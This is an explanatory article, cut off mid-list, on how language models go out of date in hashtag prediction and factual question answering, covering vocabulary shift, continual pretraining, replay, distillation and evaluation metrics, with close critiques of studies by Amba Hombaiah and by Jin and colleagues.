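# How language models go out of date in question answering and hashtag prediction, and how they are kept current

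## What changes over time and how the loss is measured

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict words, either the next word in a sentence or one that has been blanked out. Chatbots run on such models, as do systems that answer questions, sort news comments or suggest hashtags. The text a model learns from ends at some date. After that, people coin names, elect governments and discuss new topics, and the model often performs worse on newer text. This is caused by temporal drift, a change over time in language, topics or facts that makes the text a model is used on differ from the text it learned from.

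Developers first pretrain a language model to predict text, which takes most of the computing and requires no human labels. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a much smaller set of data, often examples that people have labelled for one task, such as tweets paired with the party of the politician who wrote them. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) describes an optional step in between, in which the developer pretrains the model a little further on text close to the intended use.

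A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data ends. The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 30 April 2026, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current Claude models. A single date can mislead because training data comes from many sources, which may end at different times. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define an effective cutoff for each source. They estimate it by probing a model with successive versions of that source, and it is often far from the reported date. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap by asking models about dated news events. They give OpenAI's declared cutoff for GPT-OSS-120B as July 2024, but the model's accuracy drops in September 2023, and its answer when asked for its cutoff was September 2021.

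### The two tasks

In hashtag prediction, the model receives a post and must predict its hashtag. *Dynamic Language Models for Continuously Evolving Content* (Amba Hombaiah, Chen and colleagues, 2021) limits the task to 16 country hashtags, such as "#china" and "#uk", and the model has to choose the right one for each tweet. *Lifelong Pretraining* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) allows several correct hashtags per post, which makes the task "multi-label". Researchers like hashtags because the people who wrote the posts have already supplied the labels, and because the hashtags in use change with the news.

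In factual question answering, a model gives a short answer to a short question, such as what Donald Trump called the 2020 plan to speed up a Covid-19 vaccine (Operation Warp Speed). That example comes from *StreamingQA* (Liška, Kočiský and colleagues, 2022), which attaches a date to every question because many questions have no fixed answer without one.

### Four kinds of change

Words and hashtags enter and leave use. For example, "griezmann", the surname of a French footballer, appears in the 2014 tweets that Amba Hombaiah and colleagues collected but not in the vocabulary they built from tweets from 2013. Many of the frequent hashtags on Twitter also change from one year to the next.

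Other words stay in use but come to refer to something else. In 2014, "#usa" appeared with "#worldcup" and "ronaldo"; by 2017, it appeared with terms such as "#maga" and "#theresistance". A model that had learned the hashtag's context in 2014 would still associate it with football rather than politics in 2017.

The correct answer to a question can change even when the words in the question keep their meaning. The collection of Liška and colleagues includes a question, dated 24 February 2020, about how many countries have so far committed to the net zero target. The correct answer changes when another country commits.

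Finally, the mix of topics changes. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of software that moderates readers' comments on news sites, traced part of its classifiers' decline to the hundreds of Covid-19 stories that appeared during the test period. Classifiers trained on comments from before the pandemic did markedly worse on the topics readers were now discussing.

In real data, these changes usually happen together. Covid-19 brought a new topic, new words and new facts at once. Luu and colleagues think it is hard to separate a shift in the language from a shift in the task, and they did not try. This makes it easier to measure a loss than to identify its cause. The cause matters when choosing a repair, because updating the vocabulary does not help with a question whose answer has changed.

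### Why a new name falls into fragments

Before a model processes text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into units from a fixed list, the vocabulary. BERT, the Google model that Amba Hombaiah and colleagues built on, uses wordpieces, which are common whole words and shorter fragments. The original version has about 30,000 of them. The model stores one vector, a row of numbers, for each entry. A longer list could include more new words, but each entry adds numbers to store and train, and new words would keep appearing.

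When the tokenizer meets a word that is not in its vocabulary, it breaks the word into smaller pieces that are, down to single letters if necessary, so it can represent almost any text. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues found that a 2013 vocabulary left only 0.54 percent of the 2014 data without a representation.

That figure makes the method look better than it is. Under the 2013 vocabulary, "griezmann" is split into "gr", "##ie", "##zman" and "##n", where the double hash marks a piece that continues a word, and "#unesco" is split into "#un", "##es" and "##co". The vector for "gr" reflects all the unrelated words that contained that piece during training, so nothing in it indicates a footballer. Splitting works well enough for a new word built from meaningful parts, such as "unfriendable" ("un", "friend", "able"), but a surname has no such parts. Some hashtags lose their meaning even when every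 piece is a proper word. "#ItsComingHome" splits into "Its", "Coming" and "Home", which loses the idea of winning the football World Cup.

Further training on text that contains the name can teach a model what the sequence of fragments stands for. The developer can instead add the whole name or hashtag to the vocabulary as a single entry with its own vector. The model must then learn that vector through training. A new sense of an old word needs only further training, since the word is already in the vocabulary. *NEO-BENCH* (2024), a test of models on recent English words, classes such cases as semantic neologisms, separate from unseen words, because the spelling doesn't show that the meaning has changed.

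### Stale models, stale labels, open and closed books

A task system can go out of date in two ways. It can have a stale model, whose pretraining text is too old to include new names and usages, or stale labels, which are task examples that people annotated in an earlier period. Stale labels can hurt even a new model. Luu and colleagues give an example from their task of predicting a politician's party from a tweet. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, but the ratio had reversed by 2020. A classifier trained on the 2015 examples learns, among other things, that a tweet is more likely to be Republican.

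Experiments therefore have to state the age of both. Jin and colleagues run two versions of their tweet tests with the same up-to-date pretrained model. In the first, which they call adaptation to the latest data, they fine-tune the model on labelled examples from the newest year and test it on that year. In the second, which they call temporal generalization, they keep the newest test but fine-tune on examples from an earlier year. The second setting is common in practice because labels cost money and unlabelled text is nearly free.

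Question answering can be closed-book or open-book. In closed-book answering, the model gets only the question and must answer from its weights, the numbers set during training. In open-book answering, it also gets documents. If a search step picks those documents at question time, this is called retrieval-augmented generation. The document collection and the model that reads it can go out of date separately, so Liška and colleagues test an old model with current documents. The supplied text can also be very short. For example, Willison (2026) reproduced on a weblog a notice telling Claude that Anthropic suspended access to two of its models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. The notice adds that these events fall after Claude's training cutoff, so the notice is Claude's only source for them.

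### The remedies in brief

Researchers judge cheaper updates by comparing them with retraining from scratch on all the old and new text. Retraining this way is slow and expensive, and the new model starts to go out of date the day its data ends.

Continual pretraining trains an existing model further on newer unlabelled text. Its main danger is catastrophic forgetting, in which the new training overwrites earlier abilities or facts.

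Replay counters forgetting by mixing stored older data into each round of training. One of the recipes tested in *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) uses half of each month's training for the new month's data and spreads the other half evenly over all earlier months.

Distillation trains the updated model to match the outputs of its earlier version while it learns the new text. Jin and colleagues train on the sum of the ordinary prediction loss and α times a measure of how far the old and new outputs differ. A larger α keeps the new outputs closer to the old ones.

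Some methods penalize changes to a model's weights. The best known, elastic weight consolidation, estimates which weights mattered most for the older data and slows changes to those weights.

Retrieval gives the model current documents without changing its weights. Knowledge editing changes a small, selected part of the weights to update one fact, and aims to leave everything else unchanged.

### Scoring an answer

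Most scores in this field are based on precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that the model found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Micro-F1 is a single score computed over all posts together, so frequent hashtags dominate it. Macro-F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores for each hashtag, so a rare hashtag counts as much as a common one. For example, if 80 of 100 posts belong to "#usa" and 20 to "#uk", a model that always answers "#usa" has a micro-F1 of 0.80 but a macro-F1 of 0.44, the mean of 0.89 for "#usa" and zero for "#uk". A wide gap between the two scores usually means that the model is mostly predicting common hashtags.

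When a system ranks hashtags for a post, researchers report recall at k, the share of the post's true hashtags that appear in the top k.

For short factual answers, exact match gives a point only if the answer equals the reference after both are lowercased and stripped of punctuation and articles ("a", "an" and "the"). Word-level F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference is "University of Oxford" and the model answers "Oxford University", exact match gives 0 and word-level F1 gives 0.8, because both words of the answer appear in the reference and two of the reference's three words appear in the answer.

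Giving credit for partial matches can count wrong answers as correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests update methods on changed Wikipedia facts, and in the main version of that test it counts any answer with a word-level F1 of 0.5 or more as fully correct. By that rule, "University of Cambridge" would be marked correct when the right answer is "University of Oxford", because two of the three words match.

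Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and it doesn't require any questions. It is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each unit that actually came next. A perplexity of 20 means, roughly, that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely units each time. A lower perplexity is better. Using this measure, Lazaridou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models are worse at predicting text from after their training period. Because most units in any text are ordinary words that hardly age, Li and colleagues also compute perplexity over proper nouns alone when they test factual knowledge from Wikipedia.

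### The evaluation matrix

A single score from one date cannot separate learning from forgetting. The usual tool is a table that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) for image classifiers that learn a series of tasks. After each round of training, they tested the model on every task, past and future, and recorded the scores in a new row. To measure drift over time, researchers replace the tasks with time periods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* adds a row 0 with the model's scores before any update.

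In this invented example, a question-answering model receives three updates, one on each quarter's news. After every update, it answers the same three sets of questions, one set per quarter. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Quarter 1 questions | Quarter 2 questions | Quarter 3 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0: before any update | 40 | 34 | 30 |
| Row 1: after the quarter 1 update | 58 | 42 | 33 |
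| Row 2: after the quarter 2 update | 53 | 60 | 41 |
| Row 3: after the quarter 3 update | 47 | 55 | 62 |

R(i,k) is the score in row i under quarter k. Adaptation is the rise in a column when the matching update arrives. The score rises from 42 to 60 on quarter 2 questions and from 41 to 62 on quarter 3 questions. Forgetting is the later fall in the same column. The score on quarter 1 questions peaks at 58, then falls to 53 and then 47 after updates with later news.

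In row 0, the original model's score drops ten points over three quarters, but this may be because the quarter 3 questions are harder. Luu and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the test set fixed and varying the age of the training data, which amounts to comparing scores within a column.

Two averages summarize the table. Backward transfer measures how later updates changed the scores on earlier periods. With K updates in all, it is the mean of R(K,k) − R(k,k) over every k before K. In the example, the differences are 47 − 58 = −11 and 55 − 60 = −5, so backward transfer is −8 points. A negative value means forgetting. Forward transfer measures whether earlier updates helped on a period before its own update. It is the mean of R(k−1,k) − R(0,k) for k from 2 to K. In the example, the differences are 42 − 34 = 8 and 41 − 30 = 11, so forward transfer is 9.5 points.

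Papers sometimes use the same names for different formulas, so readers should check the definitions before comparing results. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract the score of a randomly initialised network instead of R(0,k). A random network answers practically no factual questions, so their formula would turn the 9.5 into about 41.5, most of it knowledge the model had before the first update. Li and colleagues first subtract from each cell the score of a reference model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. They then average all the cells below the diagonal for backward transfer and all those above it for forward transfer. Their backward transfer score is lower if the model learned a period badly in the first place, whereas R(K,k) − R(k,k) measures only what the model lost afterwards.

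A method that never updates the model repeats row 0 in every later row, so its backward transfer is exactly zero, which counts as no forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore compare models first by the average of the last row (54.7 in the example) and use the transfer figures to choose between models with similar averages.

When facts change, a lower score on an older test set is not necessarily a fault. If the quarter 1 set asks who holds an office, with no date in the question, and the holder changes in quarter 3, a correctly updated model gives the new name and is marked wrong under the old answer key. Jin and colleagues do not measure retention on their tweets because, they argue, few people need a model to do well on outdated ones. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* separately scores Wikipedia facts that changed between two monthly snapshots and facts that stayed the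 same, such as the place where Jibra'il Dallal died (Aleppo). A drop on the unchanged facts is damage, because their old answers are still correct.

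## Yearly Twitter models and country hashtags

In 2021, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues at Google Research measured how much worse a BERT model performs when its pretraining text is a year older than the tweets it is tested on, and how much of that loss a short update recovers. BERT is now an old and very small model, so the differences between the scores they reported are more useful today than the scores themselves.

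### One model for each year

The team took public tweets from 2013 to 2019 from the Internet Archive and randomly sampled 50 million from each year, 45 million for training and 5 million for evaluation. To make each year's model, they started from the public BERT, which had been trained on Wikipedia and books, and continued its pretraining on that year's tweets alone. In this training, up to five tokens of each tweet are hidden and the model predicts them from the rest. Training ran for 2.6 million steps, each an update of the weights after a batch of 256 tweets, so the model went through its 45 million tweets about 15 times. The team calls the result a base model.

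For the test, they collected tweets that carried one of the 16 country hashtags, 472,000 from 2014 and 407,000 from 2017. They deleted the country hashtag and the country's name from each tweet and had the model choose the missing hashtag. One of the 2014 tweets celebrates a shootout that the ice hockey player T. J. Oshie won against Russia and also carries the tag "#Sochi2014". The model has to infer the right answer, "#usa", from the player, the opponent and the event.

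They fine-tuned each base model on 70 percent of these tweets, used 15 percent for development, and tested it on the remaining 15 percent, about 71,000 tweets for 2014 and 61,000 for 2017. The fine-tuning tweets always came from the same year as the test tweets, so only the pretrained model could be out of date.

The random split makes the test easier than real use because it puts tweets about the same match or election in both the training and test sets, whereas a deployed system has to label next month's tweets. The team also doesn't report removing the test tweets from the pretraining data, which came from the same archive. A 2014 base model may have seen some of the 2014 test tweets with the country hashtag still in place. The 2013 model could not have seen them, so the gap between the two may be partly due to memorization.

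### What a year's delay cost

On the 2017 tweets, the 2016 base model had a micro-F1 of 0.418 and a macro-F1 of 0.265, compared with 0.561 and 0.493 for the 2017 base model. The one-year delay lowered micro-F1 by about a quarter and macro-F1 by almost half, which means that performance fell most for the less common countries.

The gap on the 2014 tweets is much larger, with a micro-F1 of 0.124 for the 2013 model and 0.467 for the 2014 model. But the 2013 model's macro-F1 was only 0.014, which suggests a different problem. A model that gave every tweet the same hashtag and was right 12.4 percent of the time would get the same score. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.124 / 1.124 = 0.22 on that hashtag and zero on the other 15, so its macro-F1 would be 0.22 / 16 = 0.014. The 2013 model had not learned the task at all, even though it had about 330,000 current examples to learn from.

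Amba Hombaiah and colleagues attribute this collapse to a larger change in vocabulary between 2013 and 2014 than between 2016 and 2017. By their own measure, though, about 23,400 of the 40,000 most frequent hashtags carried over from 2013 to 2014, and about 25,200 from 2016 to 2017. A difference of 1,800 hashtags seems too small to explain why one model works fairly well and the other doesn't work.

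The fine-tuning may be part of the explanation. The team reports a learning rate of 5e-8, while *BERT* (2018) recommends rates between 2e-5 and 5e-5, 400 to 1,000 times higher. With Adam, BERT's training algorithm, one step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the team's 300,000 fine-tuning steps could move a weight by about 0.015 in total. At the lowest rate recommended for BERT, 750 steps could move it as far. If 5e-8 is not a misprint, fine-tuning barely changed the models, and the scores mostly reflect what each one had already learned in pretraining. In that case, a stale model might catch up more with normal fine-tuning than it did here. Either way, the 2017 pair is the better estimate of the effect of a year's delay.

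### How fast the vocabulary turns over

To measure vocabulary shift, the team listed the 40,000 most frequent units of each year and compared two years' lists with this formula:

shift = 1 − (units on both lists) / (units on either list)

The shift is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with nothing in common. Between those values, it is larger than the share of the list that has been replaced. If each list has N units and c of them are on both, the two lists together contain 2N − c distinct units, because the shared units count only once. Solving for c gives c = 2N(1 − shift) / (2 − shift). The hashtag shift from 2013 to 2014 was 58.75 percent, so c = 80,000 × 0.4125 / 1.4125, or about 23,400. That means about 42 percent of the hashtags were new.

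| Kind of unit | Shift, 2013 to 2014 | Shared, of 40,000 | Shift, 2013 to 2019 | Shared, of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashtags | 58.75% | 23,400 | 78.31% | 14,300 |
| Wordpieces | 19.63% | 35,600 | 38.47% | 30,500 |
| Whole words | 18.31% | 36,000 | 37.49% | 30,800 |

Wordpieces turned over as fast as whole words, so splitting words into fragments doesn't keep the list stable. Hashtags turned over about four times as fast as either in the first year. Of the hashtags on the 2013 list, 14,300 were still there in 2019, compared with the roughly 1,600 that would have been left if a random 42 percent had dropped out every year. Some hashtags therefore last for years, while a large set lasts for only one event or one season.

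The formula gives every unit the same weight. A hashtag that drops from rank 39,900 to rank 40,100 counts as a full loss, just like one that people stopped using. Two random samples from the same year would also differ near the bottom of the list, so part of the measured shift is noise. The team published no comparison of same-year samples.

The formula also misses words that stay on the list but start appearing alongside different words. The team therefore took the 1,000 words that most often appeared with each of three country hashtags in 2014 and in 2017. Between those years, the lists shifted by 44.07 percent for "#china", 45.80 percent for "#uk" and 65.59 percent for "#usa". If the team used the same formula here, only about 510 of the 1,000 words for "#usa" were on both lists.

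### Updating the vocabulary

A base model's vocabulary has 65,000 entries. For the hashtag task, 15,000 of them are whole hashtags and 50,000 are wordpieces. When a new year's tweets arrive, the update works like this:

1. Count the words in the new tweets and build a fresh list of wordpieces from them, sorted by frequency.
2. Keep every current wordpiece that is also on the fresh list, and delete the others.
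3. Fill each empty place with the most frequent fresh wordpiece that is not yet in the vocabulary.
4. Do the same for whole hashtags.

The vocabulary and the model stay the same size. Entries that remain in the vocabulary keep their learned vectors, and new entries start with random ones. One weakness is that the method doesn't keep the vectors of entries that drop out. A hashtag for an event that happens every four years can drop out in a quiet year and return with a random vector.

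Keeping hashtags whole, instead of splitting them all into wordpieces, raised the 2017 base model's micro-F1 from 0.314 to 0.561. The year-old model, which also kept hashtags whole, scored 0.418, so in this task splitting hashtags did more harm than being a year out of date. A plausible reason is that once the country's own hashtag is removed from a tweet, the other hashtags are often the best clue. In 2017, for example, "#ge2017" (the general election) and "#brexit" were among the top topics around "#uk".

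The team also tested the effect of an old vocabulary separately from that of an old model. They gave a 2017 model the wordpiece vocabulary from 2013 and retrained it on 2017 tweets. Its micro-F1 was 6.57 percent lower than with the current vocabulary, a drop from 0.561 to about 0.524. Pretraining text only one year out of date lowered micro-F1 by 0.14, so most of the loss seems to come from what the model has learned about words and topics, and less from how it splits words up. The test may understate the role of vocabulary, though, because it isn't clear whether the team also replaced the 15,000 whole hashtags with those from 2013.

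Later work has refined each part of this procedure. *RobBERT-2022* (2022) left out the deletion step for a Dutch model. It added 2,774 entries, for words such as "corona", to a vocabulary of 40,000, which made the model slightly larger.

Many newer models use byte-pair encoding, a tokenizer that builds words by joining smaller pieces in a fixed order. A new entry added to such a tokenizer may never be used. Purason, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words*, give the example of a tokenizer that builds "information" from "inform" and "ation". Adding "infor" and "mation" changes nothing, because the old joins come first. When they extended four tokenizers in the usual way, by adding entries from a separately trained one, between 3.6 and 10.5 percent of the new entries could never be reached by joining pieces. Continuing the original tokenizer's training on the new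 text brought this to zero. They also start each new entry's vector at the average of the vectors of the pieces it replaces, instead of at random. BERT's tokenizer always uses a whole new word added to its vocabulary, because it takes the longest matching piece from the left.

Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, go further and train only the vectors of the new entries, freezing every older weight. The method is meant for names such as "DOGE", the US government department, and "X", the new name of Twitter. Freezing the older weights limits forgetting, and they saw little or none in their tests. But they tested made-up words, arithmetic operators and foreign vocabulary, not names from the news. The method also can't update an old word that people start using in a new way. The vector for "#usa", for example, would keep its football associations from 2014.

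### Choosing which tweets to train on

An update with the new vocabulary starts from the previous year's base model, saved after 2 million steps, and trains it for another 600,000 steps on tweets from the new year. The team used 24 million of the 45 million available tweets and tested three signals for picking the most useful ones. They assumed that tweets contain new language if the current model handles them badly or if their representation has changed a lot.

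- **Token embedding shift.** An embedding is the vector a model has stored for a vocabulary entry. In the first round, tweets with newly added entries get more weight. In later rounds, the program compares each entry's vector before and after the last round of training, finds the entries that moved most, and favours tweets that contain them.
- **Sentence embedding shift.** The same comparison is made for one vector that stands for the whole tweet. There is nothing to compare in the first round, so only the length of the tweet counts.
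- **Masked-word loss.** The model reads the complete tweet. The program then hides one token's vector in the last layer and measures how badly the model predicts that token from the vectors around it. Those vectors already carry traces of the hidden token, because the model has read it, so this is easier than a real fill-in-the-blank test. The advantage is that the model's input doesn't change, so a live system can compute the loss while it does its normal work.

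The selection is partly random, so it favours hard tweets but still includes some easy ones. Each tweet gets a signal weight w_s and a length weight w_t, which rises with the number of wordpieces and reaches 1 at ten. The length weight is included because very short tweets tend to show large shifts for no good reason. For each tweet, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes u^(1/(0.5·w_s + 0.5·w_t)). The tweets with the highest results go into the sample. For example, a long tweet with a signal of 0.9 has a combined weight of 0.95, and a four-piece tweet with a signal of 0.1 has 0.25. The long tweet ranks higher in about 79 percent of draws, which is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.25).

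Training then runs in three rounds of 200,000 steps. The program picks 10 million tweets for the first round, then adds 8 million for the second and 6 million for the third. Each round also repeats all the tweets picked earlier, so the model trains on the first 10 million about ten times each and on the last 6 million about twice.

Choosing examples by their loss has a known flaw. A tweet can be hard to predict because it contains a new name, or because it is spam or random characters that no amount of training would make predictable. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, therefore subtract from the model's loss on a text the loss of a reference model that has already trained on that kind of text. Gibberish is hard for both, so its score is close to zero. For older text, they use the original model as the reference, so the score shows what the model has forgotten. When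 they adapted a 12-billion-weight model to legal text, the method cut forgetting by 43 percent compared with using a fixed 10 percent share of older text, and the model learned the legal text equally well. However, someone has to train the reference model on the new text first, which would use up much of the saving in a yearly Twitter update.

Training on hard examples can also damage a model. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, adapted models to medical text and found that choosing documents by their loss disturbed the weights on which the pretrained model's predictions depended most. They instead chose documents by which weights each would change. With 1 billion tokens chosen that way, a small model learned more and forgot less than it did with replay on 10 billion tokens. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues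 could not have seen such damage, because they never tested an updated model on older tweets. They also didn't use replay, or the distillation that Jin and colleagues tried on a stream of tweets, because they wanted the model to give up outdated meanings.

### What the updates gained

All scores in this table are for the country hashtag task.

| Model | 2014 micro-F1 | 2014 macro-F1 | 2017 micro-F1 | 2017 macro-F1 |
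|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model of the year before | 0.124 | 0.014 | 0.418 | 0.265 |
| Base model of the test year | 0.467 | 0.357 | 0.561 | 0.493 |
| Update, uniform random tweets | 0.583 | 0.495 | 0.656 | 0.583 |
| Update, random but favouring longer tweets | 0.586 | 0.528 | 0.656 | 0.585 |
| Update, token embedding shift | 0.628 | 0.584 | 0.670 | 0.598 |
| Update, sentence embedding shift | 0.618 | 0.562 | 0.670 | 0.600 |
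| Update, masked-word loss | 0.618 | 0.567 | 0.670 | 0.598 |

Most of the gain comes from updating the model, and choosing the tweets carefully adds a little more. In 2017, an update on randomly chosen tweets raised the stale model's micro-F1 from 0.418 to 0.656, and the best selection method added another 0.014. In 2014, the random update added 0.459 and the best selection method another 0.045. The three selection signals performed about equally in 2017, while token embedding shift was slightly ahead in 2014.

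Selection could help only a little because the sample was more than half of the available tweets. The random updates drew their 24 million tweets all at once, whereas the selective ones worked in rounds and repeated the earliest picks most often, so some of the small advantage over random selection could come from that repetition.

The team reports margins of plus or minus 0.002 to 0.003, about as large as one would expect from the random choice of 61,000 to 71,000 test tweets. The margins probably don't cover variation between training runs, so a lead of 0.014 is less secure than it looks.

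Two of the published gains don't match the table. The team reports a macro-F1 gain of 0.277 for token embedding shift over the 2014 base model, but 0.584 − 0.357 is 0.227. The 0.277 is probably a typing error, since the 63.6 percent they report for the same gain matches 0.227. They also report a micro-F1 gain of 5.4 percent for this method over the length-weighted random update, where the table gives 7.2 percent.

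More surprisingly, a one-year-old model with a short update beat a model pretrained on the test year for the full 2.6 million steps. The team suggests that the updated model did better because it had seen more text, 69 million tweets (45 million from the year before and 24 million new ones) against 45 million. That is plausible, but because the two models saw different amounts of text, the experiment can't separate the benefit of updating from the benefit of more data. A fair comparison would have used a model pretrained on both years' tweets together, which the team didn't train.

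Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022), in *TimeLMs*, came closer to separating the effect of newer data from that of more data. They pretrained a model on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, then updated it every quarter with 4.2 million more. They measured pseudo-perplexity, a version of perplexity for models like BERT that hides each token in turn and scores the model's prediction of it. Lower scores are better. On tweets from the last quarter of 2021, the model updated through the third quarter scored 4.565. Adding another 4.2 million third-quarter tweets lowered the score to 4.534, while adding 4.2 million fourth-quarter tweets instead lowered it to 4.463. About 30 percent of the improvement in the second case came from having more data, and the rest came from having newer data.

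They also compared quarterly updating with training once on all the tweets of 2020 and 2021. The updated model was slightly better on the newest quarter (4.463 against 4.489) and slightly worse on the first quarter of 2020 (4.467 against 4.319). Both gaps are small, which supports the Google team's main recommendation, at least for tweets, to update the existing model instead of starting again.

An update takes 600,000 training steps and a new base model takes 2.6 million, so updating takes 2 million fewer steps, a reduction of 76.9 percent. This figure leaves out the computing needed to score tens of millions of tweets before each round. It also covers only one update to a newly trained base model. The team never updated a model that had already been updated, so their results don't show whether the method would keep working over several years in a row.

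### A second task where nothing was out of date

The team ran the same comparison on OffensEval 2019, a public contest to detect offensive tweets. The 2018 base model had an F1 of 0.515 and the 2019 base model 0.506. The team suggests that the language of insults may not have changed much in a year.

That conclusion doesn't fit the dates of the tweets. Amba Hombaiah and colleagues describe the tweets as posted in 2019, but the organizers released the training tweets on 28 November 2018, according to the schedule on the OffensEval website. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019) reported in *SemEval-2019 Task 6* that these make up 13,240 of the 14,100 tweets in the collection. The 2018 model was therefore not stale for this task, and the 2019 model was trained mostly on tweets written after the test tweets.

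Both models, at 0.51, were also very weak. In the contest, the best system, a fine-tuned BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.829. A much simpler classifier reached 0.69, and always answering "not offensive" gave 0.42. If the Google team's F1 instead covers only the offensive class, always answering "offensive" would score about 0.50. Under either reading, the models had learned next to nothing. Their test set differed from the contest's, but that can't account for so large a gap. Such low scores would fit a fine-tuning learning rate that was far too small.

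The updated models did better here too. An update on random tweets raised F1 from 0.506 to 0.606. The best selection method reached 0.619, but the team calls its lead over the random update statistically insignificant. Since nothing was out of date, the gain of 0.10 from the random update can't come from catching up with changes in language. It is also about as large as the random update's lead over the current base model on country hashtags, which was 0.116 in 2014 and 0.095 in 2017. Both gains most likely come from the additional training text. If so, an update repairs the loss from age, and any comparable supply of additional tweets would produce the extra 0.10 above a current model.

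### Deciding when to update

The team recommends masked-word loss over the other two signals for practical use. It scored no higher than they did, but it can also serve as an alarm. In their design, a deployed model computes the loss on the tweets it is processing and stores it with them. When the average loss rises clearly, the system draws hard examples from the stored tweets, updates the vocabulary, continues pretraining, fine-tunes the model on the task again and deploys the new version. The old version keeps running until then.

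They didn't run this loop, gave no threshold for a clear rise, and left the automatic trigger to future work. A rising loss also may not mean that the model is doing worse at the task. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification* (2021), pretraining BERT on social media posts from the right period made it better at predicting hidden words, but no better at classifying posts than pretraining on the same kind of posts without regard to date. An alarm based on hidden-word loss could therefore trigger updates that the task doesn't need. Other researchers have since used changes in the trending hashtags as the trigger, which is a more direct signal for a system that recommends hashtags.

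A fixed schedule is simpler, and Loureiro and colleagues chose to update their models every three months for practical reasons. They found that a model's pseudo-perplexity rises by almost 10 percent in the year after its data ends, and that each quarterly update lowered it by 2 to 4 percent on that quarter's tweets. Some changes are too brief for a yearly update to catch. Given the sentence "I keep forgetting to bring a ..." with the last word blank, the models updated through the second and third quarters of 2020 ranked "mask" first, while the models from the quarters just before and after ranked "bag" first.

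## Continual pretraining on tweets from 2014 to 2020

Amba Hombaiah and colleagues updated each of their models only once and wanted the models to forget outdated meanings. Jin and colleagues, at the University of Southern California and Amazon's AWS AI Labs, trained one model on four years of tweets, one year at a time, and tested whether methods designed to prevent forgetting improved it. They posted the study in October 2021 and published the final version in July 2022. Their model is very small by current standards, but they varied the age of the pretraining text and the age of the labels separately, which few studies of hashtags have done.

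### One model, four sets of tweets

The team started from RoBERTa-base, a 2019 Facebook model with BERT's design and about 123 million weights. They continued its pretraining on 25 million tweets from each of 2014, 2016, 2018 and 2020, in that order. As with BERT, the model learns to predict hidden words. When training moves to a new year's tweets, the model can no longer train on the full earlier sets, because a developer may not be allowed to keep old data or may lack the money to train on all of it again.

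Jin and colleagues report 4,000 training steps per year in the main text but 8,000 in the appendix. The appendix figure is probably right, because an earlier draft also gives 8,000 and its scores for several methods are identical to the published ones. Each step uses a batch of 2,048 tweets, so training would cover 8.2 million of a year's 25 million tweets in 4,000 steps or 16.4 million in 8,000, less than one full pass either way.

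For the tests, they set aside another million tweets from each year. In the hashtag task, the model ranks that year's 200 most frequent hashtags for each tweet. In the emoji task, it picks one of 20 emoji, and the score is macro-F1. They fine-tuned the pretrained model separately for each task and year.

The hashtag score is label ranking average precision, which suits tweets with several correct hashtags. Each correct hashtag gets the share of correct hashtags among those the model ranked at or above it, and the tweet's score is the average of these shares. If a tweet has two correct hashtags and the model ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, and the score is 0.75. If a tweet has only one correct hashtag, its score is 1 divided by that hashtag's rank. The reported score is the average over all tweets, multiplied by 100.

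RoBERTa's original training text runs to February 2019, according to *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024). Only the 2020 tweets were newer than that, which limits what the experiment can show about the effect of time. Much of what RoBERTa learned from the 2014, 2016 and 2018 tweets must have been how people write on Twitter.

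### The methods and their losses

A loss is the number that training minimizes. The basic loss here is the average negative log probability the model assigned to each hidden word. Sequential pretraining uses only this loss. It starts each year's training from the previous year's weights and does nothing to preserve what the model learned before.

Adapters are small extra layers inserted into each of the model's layers, with a separate set for each year. Training changes only the new year's adapters, so it cannot overwrite what the model learned from earlier years. The drawback is that the adapters can learn only a limited amount.

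Elastic weight consolidation adds its penalty to the prediction loss:

loss = prediction loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (new value − old value)²

F estimates how strongly the model's older predictions depend on that weight, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The team used a version that keeps one running estimate of F for all past data. They report results for it only in a second experiment, on research papers, where it scored below plain sequential training on most tasks.

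For replay, the team kept a memory of 100,000 examples, balanced across the periods seen so far, and trained on one batch from it after every ten batches of new text.

Distillation keeps a frozen copy of the model from the end of training on the previous year's tweets. This copy, the teacher, processes the same tweets as the model being trained, the student. A distillation loss, weighted by α, compares the two models, and the methods differ in what it compares.

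- **Logits.** Logits are the raw scores behind the model's probabilities for each word in the vocabulary. The distillation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and the teacher's probabilities, a measure that is zero only when the two agree exactly. The team set α to 1.
- **Representations.** The loss is the squared distance between the two models' vectors for each word, taken just before the layer that makes the prediction. For this method and the two below, α is 0.1.
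- **Similarities within a batch.** Each model turns every tweet into one vector, and the program computes how similar each pair of tweets in the batch is. The student must reproduce the teacher's pattern of similarities, but the vectors themselves may change.
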